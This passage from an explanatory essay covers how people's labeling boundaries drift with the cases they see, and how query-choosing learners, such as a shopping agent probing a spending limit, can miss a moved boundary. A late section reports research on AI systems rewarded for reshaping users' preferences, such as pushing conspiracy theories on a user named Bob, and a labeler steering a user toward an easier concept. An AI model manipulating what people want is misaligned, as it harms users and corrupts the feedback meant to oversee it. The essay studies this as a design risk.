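The EvalGen participants had 40 minutes, and some stopped after ten grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour would have settled the participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs. A developer who changes the prompt or switches to another model will get new kinds of output, which can lead to new criteria. Shankar and colleagues also compare grading to the work of courts, which never completely settle some rules because new cases keep arriving.

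Because people's criteria depend on the outputs they see, we should expect new criteria when the model changes. If the model stays the same, new criteria should become less frequent as a person grades more outputs, because they will have already seen most of the common faults. For example, if one output in 20 has a particular fault, the chance that a person hasn't seen it after *n* outputs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% after ten outputs and 0.6% after 100. A rare fault could still prompt a new criterion at any time. If a fault occurs in one output in 500, the chance that a person hasn't seen it after 100 outputs is 82%.

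The same reasoning applies to a rule like "most entities must be proper nouns" if people relax it because mixed outputs turn out to be common. Their impression of how common mixed outputs are should become steadier as they grade more, but they could still change their minds for other reasons.

Some designers of grading tools already plan for criteria to change. For example, *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) lets users refine a rubric as they use it. The evidence from larger and longer studies is less clear.

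Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea that appeared both times. The researchers didn't know that one idea would be repeated. Their ratings of the repeated idea's overall quality had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same rating twice.

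The ratings don't show that the researchers' standards drifted, despite the paper's title. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be strong evidence that a person's view had changed.

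The researchers also rated each idea on eight fixed qualities, such as originality and clarity, so they couldn't add a criterion. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each quality contributed to the overall rating, but the researchers could still have reinterpreted the qualities. Agreement between the two rounds, after correcting for chance, was 0.60 for originality and only 0.28 for clarity. Some researchers may have changed their idea of what makes a proposal clear, or they may never have had a firm one, and two ratings of each idea aren't enough to tell which.

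In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), pedagogy experts made smaller changes to the grading criteria for a chatbot meant to advise university instructors. One of the researchers spent twelve weeks with the team building the chatbot. The team drafted the criteria and held three workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with an automatic grader's scores, and then used the chatbot themselves. They clarified wording, adjusted rating scales and added context, but made no major structural changes after using the chatbot.

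This is some evidence that new outputs don't always transform people's criteria. But each workshop lasted only an hour and a half, so the study wasn't a long test of drift, even though it spanned twelve weeks. The experts also couldn't see how changing a criterion would affect the automatic scores, and the researchers think this kept the experts' edits small.

More grading can also lead people to use fewer criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated language model answers over three rounds. Their evaluations drifted, and they merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. They also favored dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. This preference looks more like a grading error than concept evolution, since few people would say on reflection that many references make an answer good. An evaluator who saw that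 the references were worthless would probably want to change the grade rather than the criterion.

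## Do the cases a person is shown move the boundary?

In the EvalGen study, an output such as "Nike" raised a question the grader hadn't considered. A boundary might also move because the mix of items has changed, even if no item raises a new question. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) by gradually showing people fewer clear members of a category. People then counted more of the doubtful items as members.

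### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other group, this share (the *prevalence* of blue) was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from dot 351 onward.

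Levari and colleagues compared the first 200 answers with the last 200. In the stable group, students were as likely to call a given color blue at the end as at the start. In the other group, students became more likely to call a given color blue, mainly for colors in the middle of the range. Students were randomly assigned to the groups, and both groups had the same amount of practice and time to get tired. The relabeling studies had no such comparison, so this is much better evidence that the items people saw changed their answers.

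The shift was hard to prevent. It happened even when students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and it was about as large when the dots became rarer all at once. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the intermediate dots blue. The two EvalGen participants who accepted mixed outputs after seeing many of them changed in a similar way, although they had noticed the change and could explain it.

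Another experiment, with 91 students, tested whether instructions and money would reduce the shift. Some students were told to do their best to give a color the same answer if they saw it again. Others got the same instruction and could win a $10 bonus by being among the five most consistent people. The paper measures the shift with regression coefficients, which can be compared within this experiment but don't translate directly into a percentage of dots. Relative to the stable group, the coefficient was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. Compared with no instruction, the bonus therefore seems to have reduced the shift by about a third, while the instruction alone didn't reduce it.

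The last two experiments used categories more like the ones people label for a computer. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the other, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. They could take as long as they liked over each proposal, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing each item for only half a second.

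Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues adapted this last design in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (2024). They gave 138 students 240 short descriptions, such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw", and asked whether each was part of a mental illness. When clear cases became rare, students' answers shifted toward "yes", with an odds ratio of 1.66. If that ratio covers the whole session, a 50% chance of a "yes" would rise to about 62%.

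Speerforck and colleagues call their effects small, and the evidence for them is fairly weak (p = 0.02, with an estimated 65% chance of detecting an effect of this size). In their fitted model, the group whose clear cases became rare was less inclined to say "yes" at the start, when both groups saw the same mix of cases, so it may have been partly catching up with the other group when its "yes" answers later rose.

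### Why a change in the mix would move the boundary

One explanation is that people judge an item partly by comparing it with the others they have seen. The range-frequency model, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, puts this in a formula:

judgment = *w* × range position + (1 − *w*) × rank.

The range position is how far the item lies along the range from the lowest item in the set to the highest. The rank is the share of items that fall below the item. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1.

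Suppose we number the dots from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), set *w* to 0.5, and a person says "blue" when the judgment is above 0.5. If the dots are spread evenly, the boundary is at 50. Now suppose only 6% of the dots come from the blue half. Dot 35 still has a range position of 0.35, but about 66% of the dots are now more purple. The judgment of dot 35 is (0.35 + 0.66)/2, or just over 0.5, so the boundary has moved from 50 to about 35.

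These numbers are only an illustration. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the color shift, and the range-frequency model could predict its size and timing. A rival model that adjusts a person's threshold as they go could also predict both. In a separate task, people rated how similar the colors were without naming any category, and the mix of colors changed those ratings too. This suggests that people weren't just pressing "blue" more often to even out their answers.

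### The low-prevalence effect

Most earlier research on rare items found the opposite. People looking for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, say "yes" less often and miss it more often. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. For example, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

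To measure the effect, researchers separate how well people can tell targets from other items from how willing they are to say "yes". Let *H* be the share of targets that get a "yes" and *F* the share of other items that get one. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Someone who says "yes" to 80% of targets and 20% of other items has a sensitivity of 1.7 and a criterion of 0. If those shares fall to 63% and 9%, sensitivity stays at 1.7 but the criterion rises to 0.5. The person can tell the items apart as well as before but wants more evidence before saying "yes".

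*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true effect is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to find the most extreme shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. But publication bias alone is unlikely to produce an effect this large.

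### How feedback and expertise affect the direction

Lyu and colleagues wanted to know why rare targets made people stricter in one line of research and looser in the other. They had online workers do the dots task twice, once with feedback on every answer and once without, and analyzed the results of 51 of them. When blue became rare, workers called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it.

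They suggest that people watch different things with and without feedback. Suppose someone misjudges 20% of the dots of each kind. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, they miss 10 blue dots and wrongly say "blue" 10 times. If only 10 are blue, they miss 2 and wrongly say "blue" 18 times. Feedback shows them that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter about calling a dot blue. Without feedback, they notice only that they keep saying "not blue". They may suspect that they are being too strict and start calling more dots blue.

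The meta-analysis also found that the shift toward strictness was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every item whether they were right, although the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). In visual search, removing feedback seems to weaken the low-prevalence effect but not usually to reverse it.

Medical images give a similar result. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, look for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Among those who hadn't yet had any feedback, the average criterion moved from 0.04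 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Both averages became looser, but these subgroups had only 13 and 9 people, so a modest shift could easily have gone undetected.

A much larger study, Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), also found little effect. It collected over 300,000 judgments from 803 people on whether skin lesions were cancerous. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 when cancers were common and 0.31 when they were rare, a difference well within the range of chance.

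The difference between dots and cells may arise because whether a cell is a blast cell doesn't depend on what the viewer thinks. It therefore makes sense to take rarity into account when judging cells. Suppose a certain smudged look is twice as common in blast cells as in normal ones. If half of all cells are blast cells, a smudged cell has a 67% chance of being one. If only a fifth are, the chance is 33%. A technologist who stops calling smudged cells blast cells when blast cells become rare is making a better guess, with the same concept of a blast cell as before. There is no hidden fact like this about whether a bluish-purple dot is blue, so the rarity of blue dots is no reason to stop calling it blue.

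This could also explain some of the results on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) showed X-rays to doctors and medical students without giving feedback during the task. Specialists who saw hip fractures in their daily work were stricter when 20% of the images had fractures than when 80% did, while the other participants were looser. Specialists may have had firmer expectations about how often fractures occur. But the interaction between expertise and fracture rate only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and neither group's change was significant by itself. The two sets also shared only 15 of their 50 images, so the choice of images may account for some of the difference. Across the visual search studies, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

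The woman sorting cat pictures for her own use is in much the same position as the students in the dots experiments. Those experiments suggest that if clear cats become rare, she will count more of the doubtful ones as cats. But the medical studies suggest that the shift will be small or absent when she is trying to find out a fact.

### The order of items

The experiments described so far changed the overall mix of cases, but labels can also depend on the few items that came just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found this in three sets of labels from online workers. A poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one, and giving a label once could make a worker more or less likely to give it again.

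*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator felt a run of highly subjective texts made them give lower subjectivity scores to the next texts. This is the same kind of contrast as in the dots experiments, where a bluish-purple dot looks bluer among purple dots. It is one person's impression, but it is useful because it describes a change of standard rather than a loss of attention.

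Other order effects may have nothing to do with the concept. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled texts in batches. Runs of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 items to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three. The paper treats this as a sign that tired annotators were labeling automatically. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people labeled the emotion in a speaker's utterances differently when they heard them in order rather than shuffled. What someone has just said is evidence of how they feel, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the boundary moved.

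When cases appear in random order and their mix stays the same, the boundary may not shift overall. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label uses of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. They gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the other changed two to it and none away. This fits the stable groups in the dots experiments. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from 2026 papers. But the rate was flat within each batch and the annotator did the batches on different days, so a gradual reaction to the items seems an unlikely cause.

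Not everything that happens early in a task affects later labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's suggestions for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens made no difference to people's answers on the next seven. However, this task had correct answers, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that in surveys, the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

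### Can a learner's queries change the answers?

Uncertainty sampling is designed to select mostly items near the model's boundary, so the person sees fewer clear members than they would in a random sample. They also get no feedback on whether they are right. The dots experiments found a shift under these conditions. The queries can also be harder for people. In *dopanim* (2024), a study with photographs of similar-looking animals, people took almost a second longer on average to label the images that uncertainty sampling chose.

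A limited search found no experiment on whether the choice of queries in active learning moves a person's boundary, so the argument that it does is an inference from other tasks. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) comes close to the question when it notes that both the queries and the labelers' behavior may change systematically during labeling, but the change in behavior it mentions is fatigue.

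The usual simulations can't test whether the cases a person sees move the boundary. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling when items near a boundary were more likely to have wrong labels. The simulation fixed every error before the learner's first query and used the same errors for both methods, so an item's label never depended on what else the learner had asked about. That is a sensible way to study mistakes, but it rules out any effect of the queries on the answers.

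In the dots experiments, Levari and colleagues made clear members rare and clear non-members more common. Uncertainty sampling makes both rare, so we can't predict from those experiments that people will count more cases as members. The range-frequency model suggests that the direction of the shift depends on where the learner's boundary is.

Suppose we score pictures from 0 to 100 by how catlike the woman finds them, and her boundary is at 50. The learner's boundary is too low, at 40, and its queries are spread evenly between 30 and 50. She still remembers the full range, so a picture at 42 has a range position of 0.42. It is also more catlike than 60% of the recent pictures, and weighting the two values equally gives a judgment of 0.51. Her boundary has therefore moved from 50 to about 42, close to the learner's mistaken one. If the learner's boundary had been at 50, with queries from 40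 to 60, hers would have stayed at 50.

If this is right, a person's answers would move toward the learner's guess and could partly confirm an early mistake. The effect should be strongest for categories that people judge by degree, such as "healthy food". It should be weaker once the woman has a rule like "house cats only", since she can apply that to a lion without comparing it with other pictures. Cat pictures also differ in more than one way, so seeing a lot of posters might change her view of posters without changing her view of lions.

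This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could start one group with a learner whose boundary is too generous and another with a learner whose boundary is too strict, and include the same few doubtful pictures in both sets of queries. If the first group labeled more of those pictures as cats than the second did, the queries would have moved people's boundary. A third group could see the same queries with clear cats and clear non-cats mixed in at a steady rate. If that kept their answers stable, designers would have a simple remedy, though each clear picture would use up a query on a label the model could probably have predicted.

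## Is there a fixed boundary to find, and which answer should count?

If a person's boundary already had a definite position, a learner's queries that move it make the person's answers less accurate. But if the position was still open, the queries help the person decide it, and the new answer isn't wrong just because it differs from the old one.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about preferences. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of decision-making research, quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them believes that each is a ball or a strike before he speaks, though he may misjudge it, while the last believes that his call makes it one. An intermediate view about labels is that a concept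 starts out vague and becomes fixed as the person decides more cases.

### The fixed-concept view

On this view, the woman's concept already covers the lion when she first sees it, and her labels reflect that concept with occasional errors. This fits Simard and colleagues' definition of a concept as a mapping from every possible example to a label.

People often mean things they haven't thought about, so the woman might say she meant house cats all along, even if she had never thought about lions. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) discusses a similar example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asks you to show the children a game, and you teach them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can fairly protest that they didn't mean that sort of game, even if they had never thought of dice.

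Hart replies that such cases are rare in law. The dice example is easy because hardly anyone wants children to learn gambling. In most disputed cases, several answers are about equally attractive, so it is more accurate to say the judge chooses one. But he allows that people interpreting their own wishes may feel they are recognizing an answer rather than choosing it. The woman is interpreting her own wishes, so Hart's reply applies less to her than to a judge.

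A stronger reply is that deciding can itself produce the feeling of having meant something all along. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, and then choose between two job offers. When the students rated the features again just after choosing, their ratings favored the chosen job more strongly than before. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before people commit to a choice, so it isn't only an excuse they make afterward. In the same way, wildness may come to seem more important to the woman as she makes up her mind to exclude the lion.

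### The settling view

The best argument that concepts start vague and then settle also comes from Hart. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and had decided to exclude them to keep the park quiet. They hadn't decided whether to stop a child from playing with an electric toy car for the same reason, because they hadn't imagined one. When a toy car turns up, someone has to weigh the child's fun against the quiet. Their decision makes the rule's aim more definite, so the next toy car is an easy case.

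If labeling works like this, the woman's decision about the lion should also settle the question for tigers and leopards. After enough such decisions, she would have few questions left.

But a decision about toy cars doesn't settle what to do about bicycles, roller skates or airplanes, which are Hart's other examples. He writes that nature and human invention keep producing new variants of familiar things. For a similar reason, Shankar and colleagues doubted that people's grading criteria would ever settle completely.

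Even a clear case can become unclear in a new setting. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered Hart with the example of a working army truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should exclude this one. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller wanted to show that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. The woman could have the same trouble if the next picture shows a stuffed tabby in a museum, even though a tabby is her clearest example of a cat.

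### The open-concept view

On the open-concept view, some cases have no answer until the person decides, and new kinds of case can always arise. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature of concepts *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, given everything people have said with the word and all the facts about the object.

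Waismann's first example is a cat. Suppose you go next door to check whether a cat is there, and you see it, pat it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. How people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't settle which, because nobody has had to classify such an animal.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague, but people could make it precise by agreeing which shades on a color chart count. They can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the gaps are. Shapiro and Roberts point out that the gaps often appear when things that always occurred together start to occur separately. For example, "mother" was clear enough until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the baby and a third raise it. The lion is a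 milder example, since it belongs to the cat family but isn't a house cat.

Hart says much the same about rules. A word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the facts don't dictate the answer and the person applying the rule has to decide. Hart later used the term "open texture" too, but Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against applying Hart's version to the stricter philosophical questions that concerned Waismann.

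The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke held that words such as "gold" refer to natural kinds, whose boundaries scientists discover. On this view, a strange new sample either is or isn't gold, even if nobody knows which. This works well for a zoologist, who would accept a genetic test to decide what is a cat, but less well for someone collecting pictures of pets. Shapiro and Roberts note that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges, and neither is making a mistake.

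*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises another objection, that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If the woman hesitates over the lion, that shows she doesn't know the answer yet, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

This makes experiments on preferences useful, because they test whether different ways of asking uncover the same answer. Slovic describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets:

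- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet wins 9 chips on average. Players choosing between the bets picked each about equally often. They then named the lowest price they would accept for each one. About 88% set a higher price on the bet with the 79-chip prize, including 87% of those who had just chosen the other bet. This is probably because people setting a price start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it.

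If the players had a fixed ranking of the two bets, both questions should have revealed it. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. *The Construction of Preference*, a later book of the same title edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that people may use whatever cues are available to do so, including misleading ones.

However, economists eventually got rid of these reversals in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and were harshly penalized for inconsistency. This supports the settling view, because it shows that unstable answers can become stable with practice. But a penalty for inconsistency gives people a reason to pick one ranking and stick to it, whether or not they held it before. Someone sorting pictures for her own use also normally gets no feedback or penalties.

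### Which observations would distinguish the views?

Labels can change under all three views, so we can't use a figure like the experts' 81.7% self-consistency to choose between them. But the views predict different patterns in later sessions. If the concept is fixed and the errors are random, only about half of the changed labels should last in a third session. If the concept is settling, changes should last and become steadily rarer. If it is open, changes should become rarer for familiar kinds of item but start again when a new kind appears.

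The best evidence on categories comes from *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019). Sixty students decided whether 132 items belonged to various categories, then did it again about a month later. They changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and sports, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Most of the items were borderline. Everyone gave the same answer both times for only eight items, including goldfish, trout and hammers, which look like good examples of Hart's core.

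Verheyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the students had moved a threshold or switched to a different criterion. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* gives the example of people who count an activity as a sport if it is physically demanding enough. Someone with a high threshold might accept hiking but not darts, and someone with a low threshold might accept both. Nobody using this criterion should accept darts but reject hiking, so a person who does is probably using a different one, such as whether the activity is competitive.

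A statistical model based on this idea sorted the students into two groups for each category, according to the criterion they seemed to use. In the second session, 73% of the students changed groups for at least one of the six categories. Some may have fit both groups about equally well and switched by chance. But if the result is broadly right, many people's answers don't come from a single fixed criterion plus random error.

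The students may have been drawing on different fixed meanings rather than making up a new criterion each time. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people have several meanings available, such as the zoologist's and the cook's ideas of a fish, and don't always retrieve the same one. With only two sessions, we can't tell whether a student has switched for good or is going back and forth.

Changing the order of the items would be a sharper test. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two groups that label the same pictures in different orders. One group sees lions early, which may suggest the rule "house cats only". The other first sees a wildcat living in someone's kitchen, which may suggest "any cat small enough to keep at home". A month later, both groups label all the pictures again. If each person had a fixed concept from the start, about the same share of each group should count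 wildcats as cats. A lasting difference would mean that the order helped decide the concept.

If the groups did agree, it would be harder to say why. People may have had the same concept all along, or they may have made the same decision because one answer appealed to nearly everyone. The difference wouldn't matter much to someone training a classifier, since the labels would be the same.

To test the settling view, researchers could wait until a person stops changing labels and then introduce a new kind of item, such as the stuffed tabby. If the person then revised labels that had seemed settled, the concept was still open. Defenders of the view could reply that the person hadn't yet seen enough cases, so defenders should say in advance how many would be enough.

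Different views may be right about different items. The evidence so far fits a mixture in which people have firm answers for goldfish and hammers, settle some unclear cases by choosing an answer, and sometimes meet a case that their earlier choices don't cover.

### Three tests for early and late answers

Suppose the woman labeled the Scottish wildcat "cat" on Monday and moved it to "not cat" on Tuesday, after seeing the lion. The later answer is better informed, because she has noticed a distinction she missed on Monday. But the lion also drew her attention to wildness, and she might not have cared about it otherwise. Monday's answer isn't neutral either, since she gave it after seeing mostly tabbies and dogs.

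One method is to show her the wildcat and the lion side by side, with both of her labels for the wildcat, and ask which label she wants. This can reveal a mistake, for example if she thought on Monday that the wildcat was somebody's pet.

The comparison can't show what she would say in every setting. The wildcat's wildness stands out next to a lion, but if it is shown next to a tabby, she may notice mainly how alike the two look. The casino players compared the bets when choosing but considered them one at a time when setting prices, and Slovic doesn't treat either answer as the true preference. It would be better to show her the wildcat with the lion and, separately, with a tabby. If her answer depends on which picture is next to it, she hasn't settled the question.

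*It helps to ask for a reason that covers both cases.* She might say, "I only want cats that people keep as pets." This explains why she excludes both the lion and the wildcat, and it can be checked against other pictures. If she still wants to include a stray tabby living in an alley, the rule needs revising.

But finding a rule doesn't prove that it is the right one. "Any member of the cat family" is just as simple and would include both animals. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. In an experiment Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose an improvement in air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. The researchers had predicted this because choosing makes people think of reasons, and there are nobler reasons to want clean air. The woman may likewise prefer the label that is easiest to defend. As with grading criteria, a good test of the rule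 is whether it predicts her labels for new pictures.

One option is to ask again after a delay, because the job experiments suggest that some changes fade quickly. In the first, with 28 students, a score for how far the ratings favored the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the decision to 0.95 just after it. A week later it was 0.10, which wasn't reliably different from the starting score. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings in three of the four groups returned to their starting level within about 15 minutes. If the woman moved the wildcat only because deciding about the lion made wildness seem important, she may move it back the next day.

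Her change may last longer than the students' did, for three reasons. The students were rating familiar things like salaries and commutes, and Simon and colleagues think people are more likely to learn something lasting when the features are new to them. The students also had no reason to keep supporting their choice, because they had been told both companies had moved out of state. Finally, the woman reversed a label, while the students only strengthened preferences they already had.

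If she calls the wildcat a cat again a week later, we can't tell from the delay alone whether Tuesday's view was a passing one or she has forgotten a good reason for it. Reminding her of the reason would help us find out. If she says "Oh yes, only pets" and changes the label again, she had probably forgotten. If the reason no longer persuades her, Tuesday's answer shouldn't count for much.

When the later answer passes all three tests, it is reasonable to use it and recheck earlier labels of the same kind. When the tests disagree, the question is still open, and picking the latest answer would hide that. She could settle it by asking what the pictures are for, as a judge might ask what the park rule is for. A wildcat would suit a guide to British wildlife but not a pet-food advertisement. If she needs pictures for both, she can give wildcats their own label, much as people now distinguish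 biological mothers from gestational ones.

### When the system influences the answer

A person can keep giving the same answer, and have a good reason for it, even though the system that asked the question helped produce that answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each of the system's actions, and let those actions change the function.

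In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and by his original preferences the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each further one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he would give them at the time, the total after three steps is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so it pays to change him.

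Using only Bob's final preferences is worse. Even a system that plans only one step ahead would do best by converting him, because the converted Bob approves. Using only his initial preferences protects him in this case, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist and later come to his senses, the system would do best by its own measure if it changed him back. So it isn't safe to always trust the early answer or always trust the late one when the system can affect what the person wants.

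Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are too cautious to be much use. One cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition, so the system does nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the system knows exactly how Bob's preferences would change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

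A labeling system could have a similar incentive if its designers train it to choose queries so that its predictions match people's final labels as often as possible. "Any picture with a cat in it" may be easier for a model to learn than "pictures where a pet cat is the main subject". The system could then score better by choosing queries that lead the woman toward the easier concept, even if she ends up with a worse collection.

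Ordinary uncertainty sampling doesn't have this incentive, because its choice of queries doesn't depend on how they will affect the person. But it could still move her boundary by accident. Either way, her final labels would match the model's predictions well, so high accuracy on those labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. With labels, a practical substitute for the do-nothing case would be a second group of people who label randomly chosen pictures, while the first group labels pictures the system chooses. If both groups then labeled the same test pictures and drew the boundary in different places, the system's choice of pictures would have influenced people.

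That wouldn't show that the influence was bad. The queries may have included a lion that people needed to see, and good teachers choose examples for this reason. We could test this by showing each group the pictures that only the other group saw and letting them revise their labels. If the people who answered the system's queries then moved their boundary toward the other group's, the queries had probably left out cases that mattered to them.

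## What happens to a learner when the boundary moves?

When someone moves a boundary, the learner still has that person's earlier answers. Its next questions determine whether it can detect that some of them are out of date. A spending limit is a good first example because its boundary is a single number.

### How halving finds a fixed limit

Suppose an AI agent does a user's shopping and has to learn the largest purchase it may make without asking. The limit is between $0 and $1,000, and the user approves anything up to it. Asking about $10, then $20 and so on could take 100 questions. Starting in the middle is much faster. If the user says yes to $500, the limit is at least $500, and if they say no, it is lower. Either answer rules out half the range, and the agent then asks about the middle of what is left.

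After *k* questions, a range of width *R* has shrunk to *R*/2ᵏ. To reach a precision of *p*, the agent therefore needs

*k* = log₂(*R*/*p*)

questions, rounded up. Six questions narrow $1,000 to $15.63, and ten narrow it to less than a dollar.

No other set of questions can guarantee a better result. Six yes-or-no answers have only 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so they can distinguish at most 64 ranges. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) notes that for most kinds of rule, a learner that may get a share ε of items wrong similarly needs at least about log(1/ε) queries. For a simple threshold, a learner that labels random items needs closer to 1/ε.

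### A limit that moves during the search

Suppose the user's limit is $600 when the agent starts asking. After two questions, the user thinks harder about what they would regret buying and lowers the limit to $300.

| Question | Answer | Range the agent has left |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | yes | $500 to $1,000 |
| $750 | no | $500 to $750 |
| *(the user's limit drops to $300)* | | |
| $625 | no | $500 to $625 |
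| $562.50 | no | $500 to $562.50 |
| $531.25 | no | $500 to $531.25 |
| $515.63 | no | $500 to $515.63 |

The agent concludes that the limit is between $500 and $515.63. All six answers fit a fixed limit of, for example, $510, so the agent sees no contradiction. But it will now make purchases between $300 and $500 that the user would refuse. More questions of the same kind won't help, because they will all be about amounts above $500. The user will keep saying no, and the agent will become more certain that the limit is $500.

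The learner could detect the problem with one more query, by asking about $500 again. The user would say no this time, and no fixed limit fits both answers.

The search misses the change because it is so efficient. Each of the 64 possible combinations of answers corresponds to a different range, so none of them can look wrong. The agent can detect a change only by asking a question whose answer it could already predict and getting a different one, and such questions are a waste if the limit is fixed.

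Asking about $500 again is more useful than asking about $200, because it would detect a drop to any amount below $500 rather than only a drop below $200. Asking about random amounts also provides some protection. If the agent picked amounts at random between $0 and $1,000, each would have a one-in-five chance of falling between $300 and $500, and ten questions would include at least one in that range 89% of the time.

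Tyrrell and Owens (1988) faced the same problem in *A rapid technique to assess the resting states of the eyes*. They wanted to measure the distance at which people's eyes focus when there is nothing to look at. This distance drifts, and an ordinary halving search goes wrong once the distance crosses a boundary the search has already set. They therefore retested the opposite boundary after two identical answers in a row. If that boundary no longer held, the search went back to the one before it.

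In the purchase example, the user says no to $750 and $625, so the fourth question would be about $500 again. The user says no, the lower boundary returns to $0, and the next question is about $312.50, halfway between $0 and $625.

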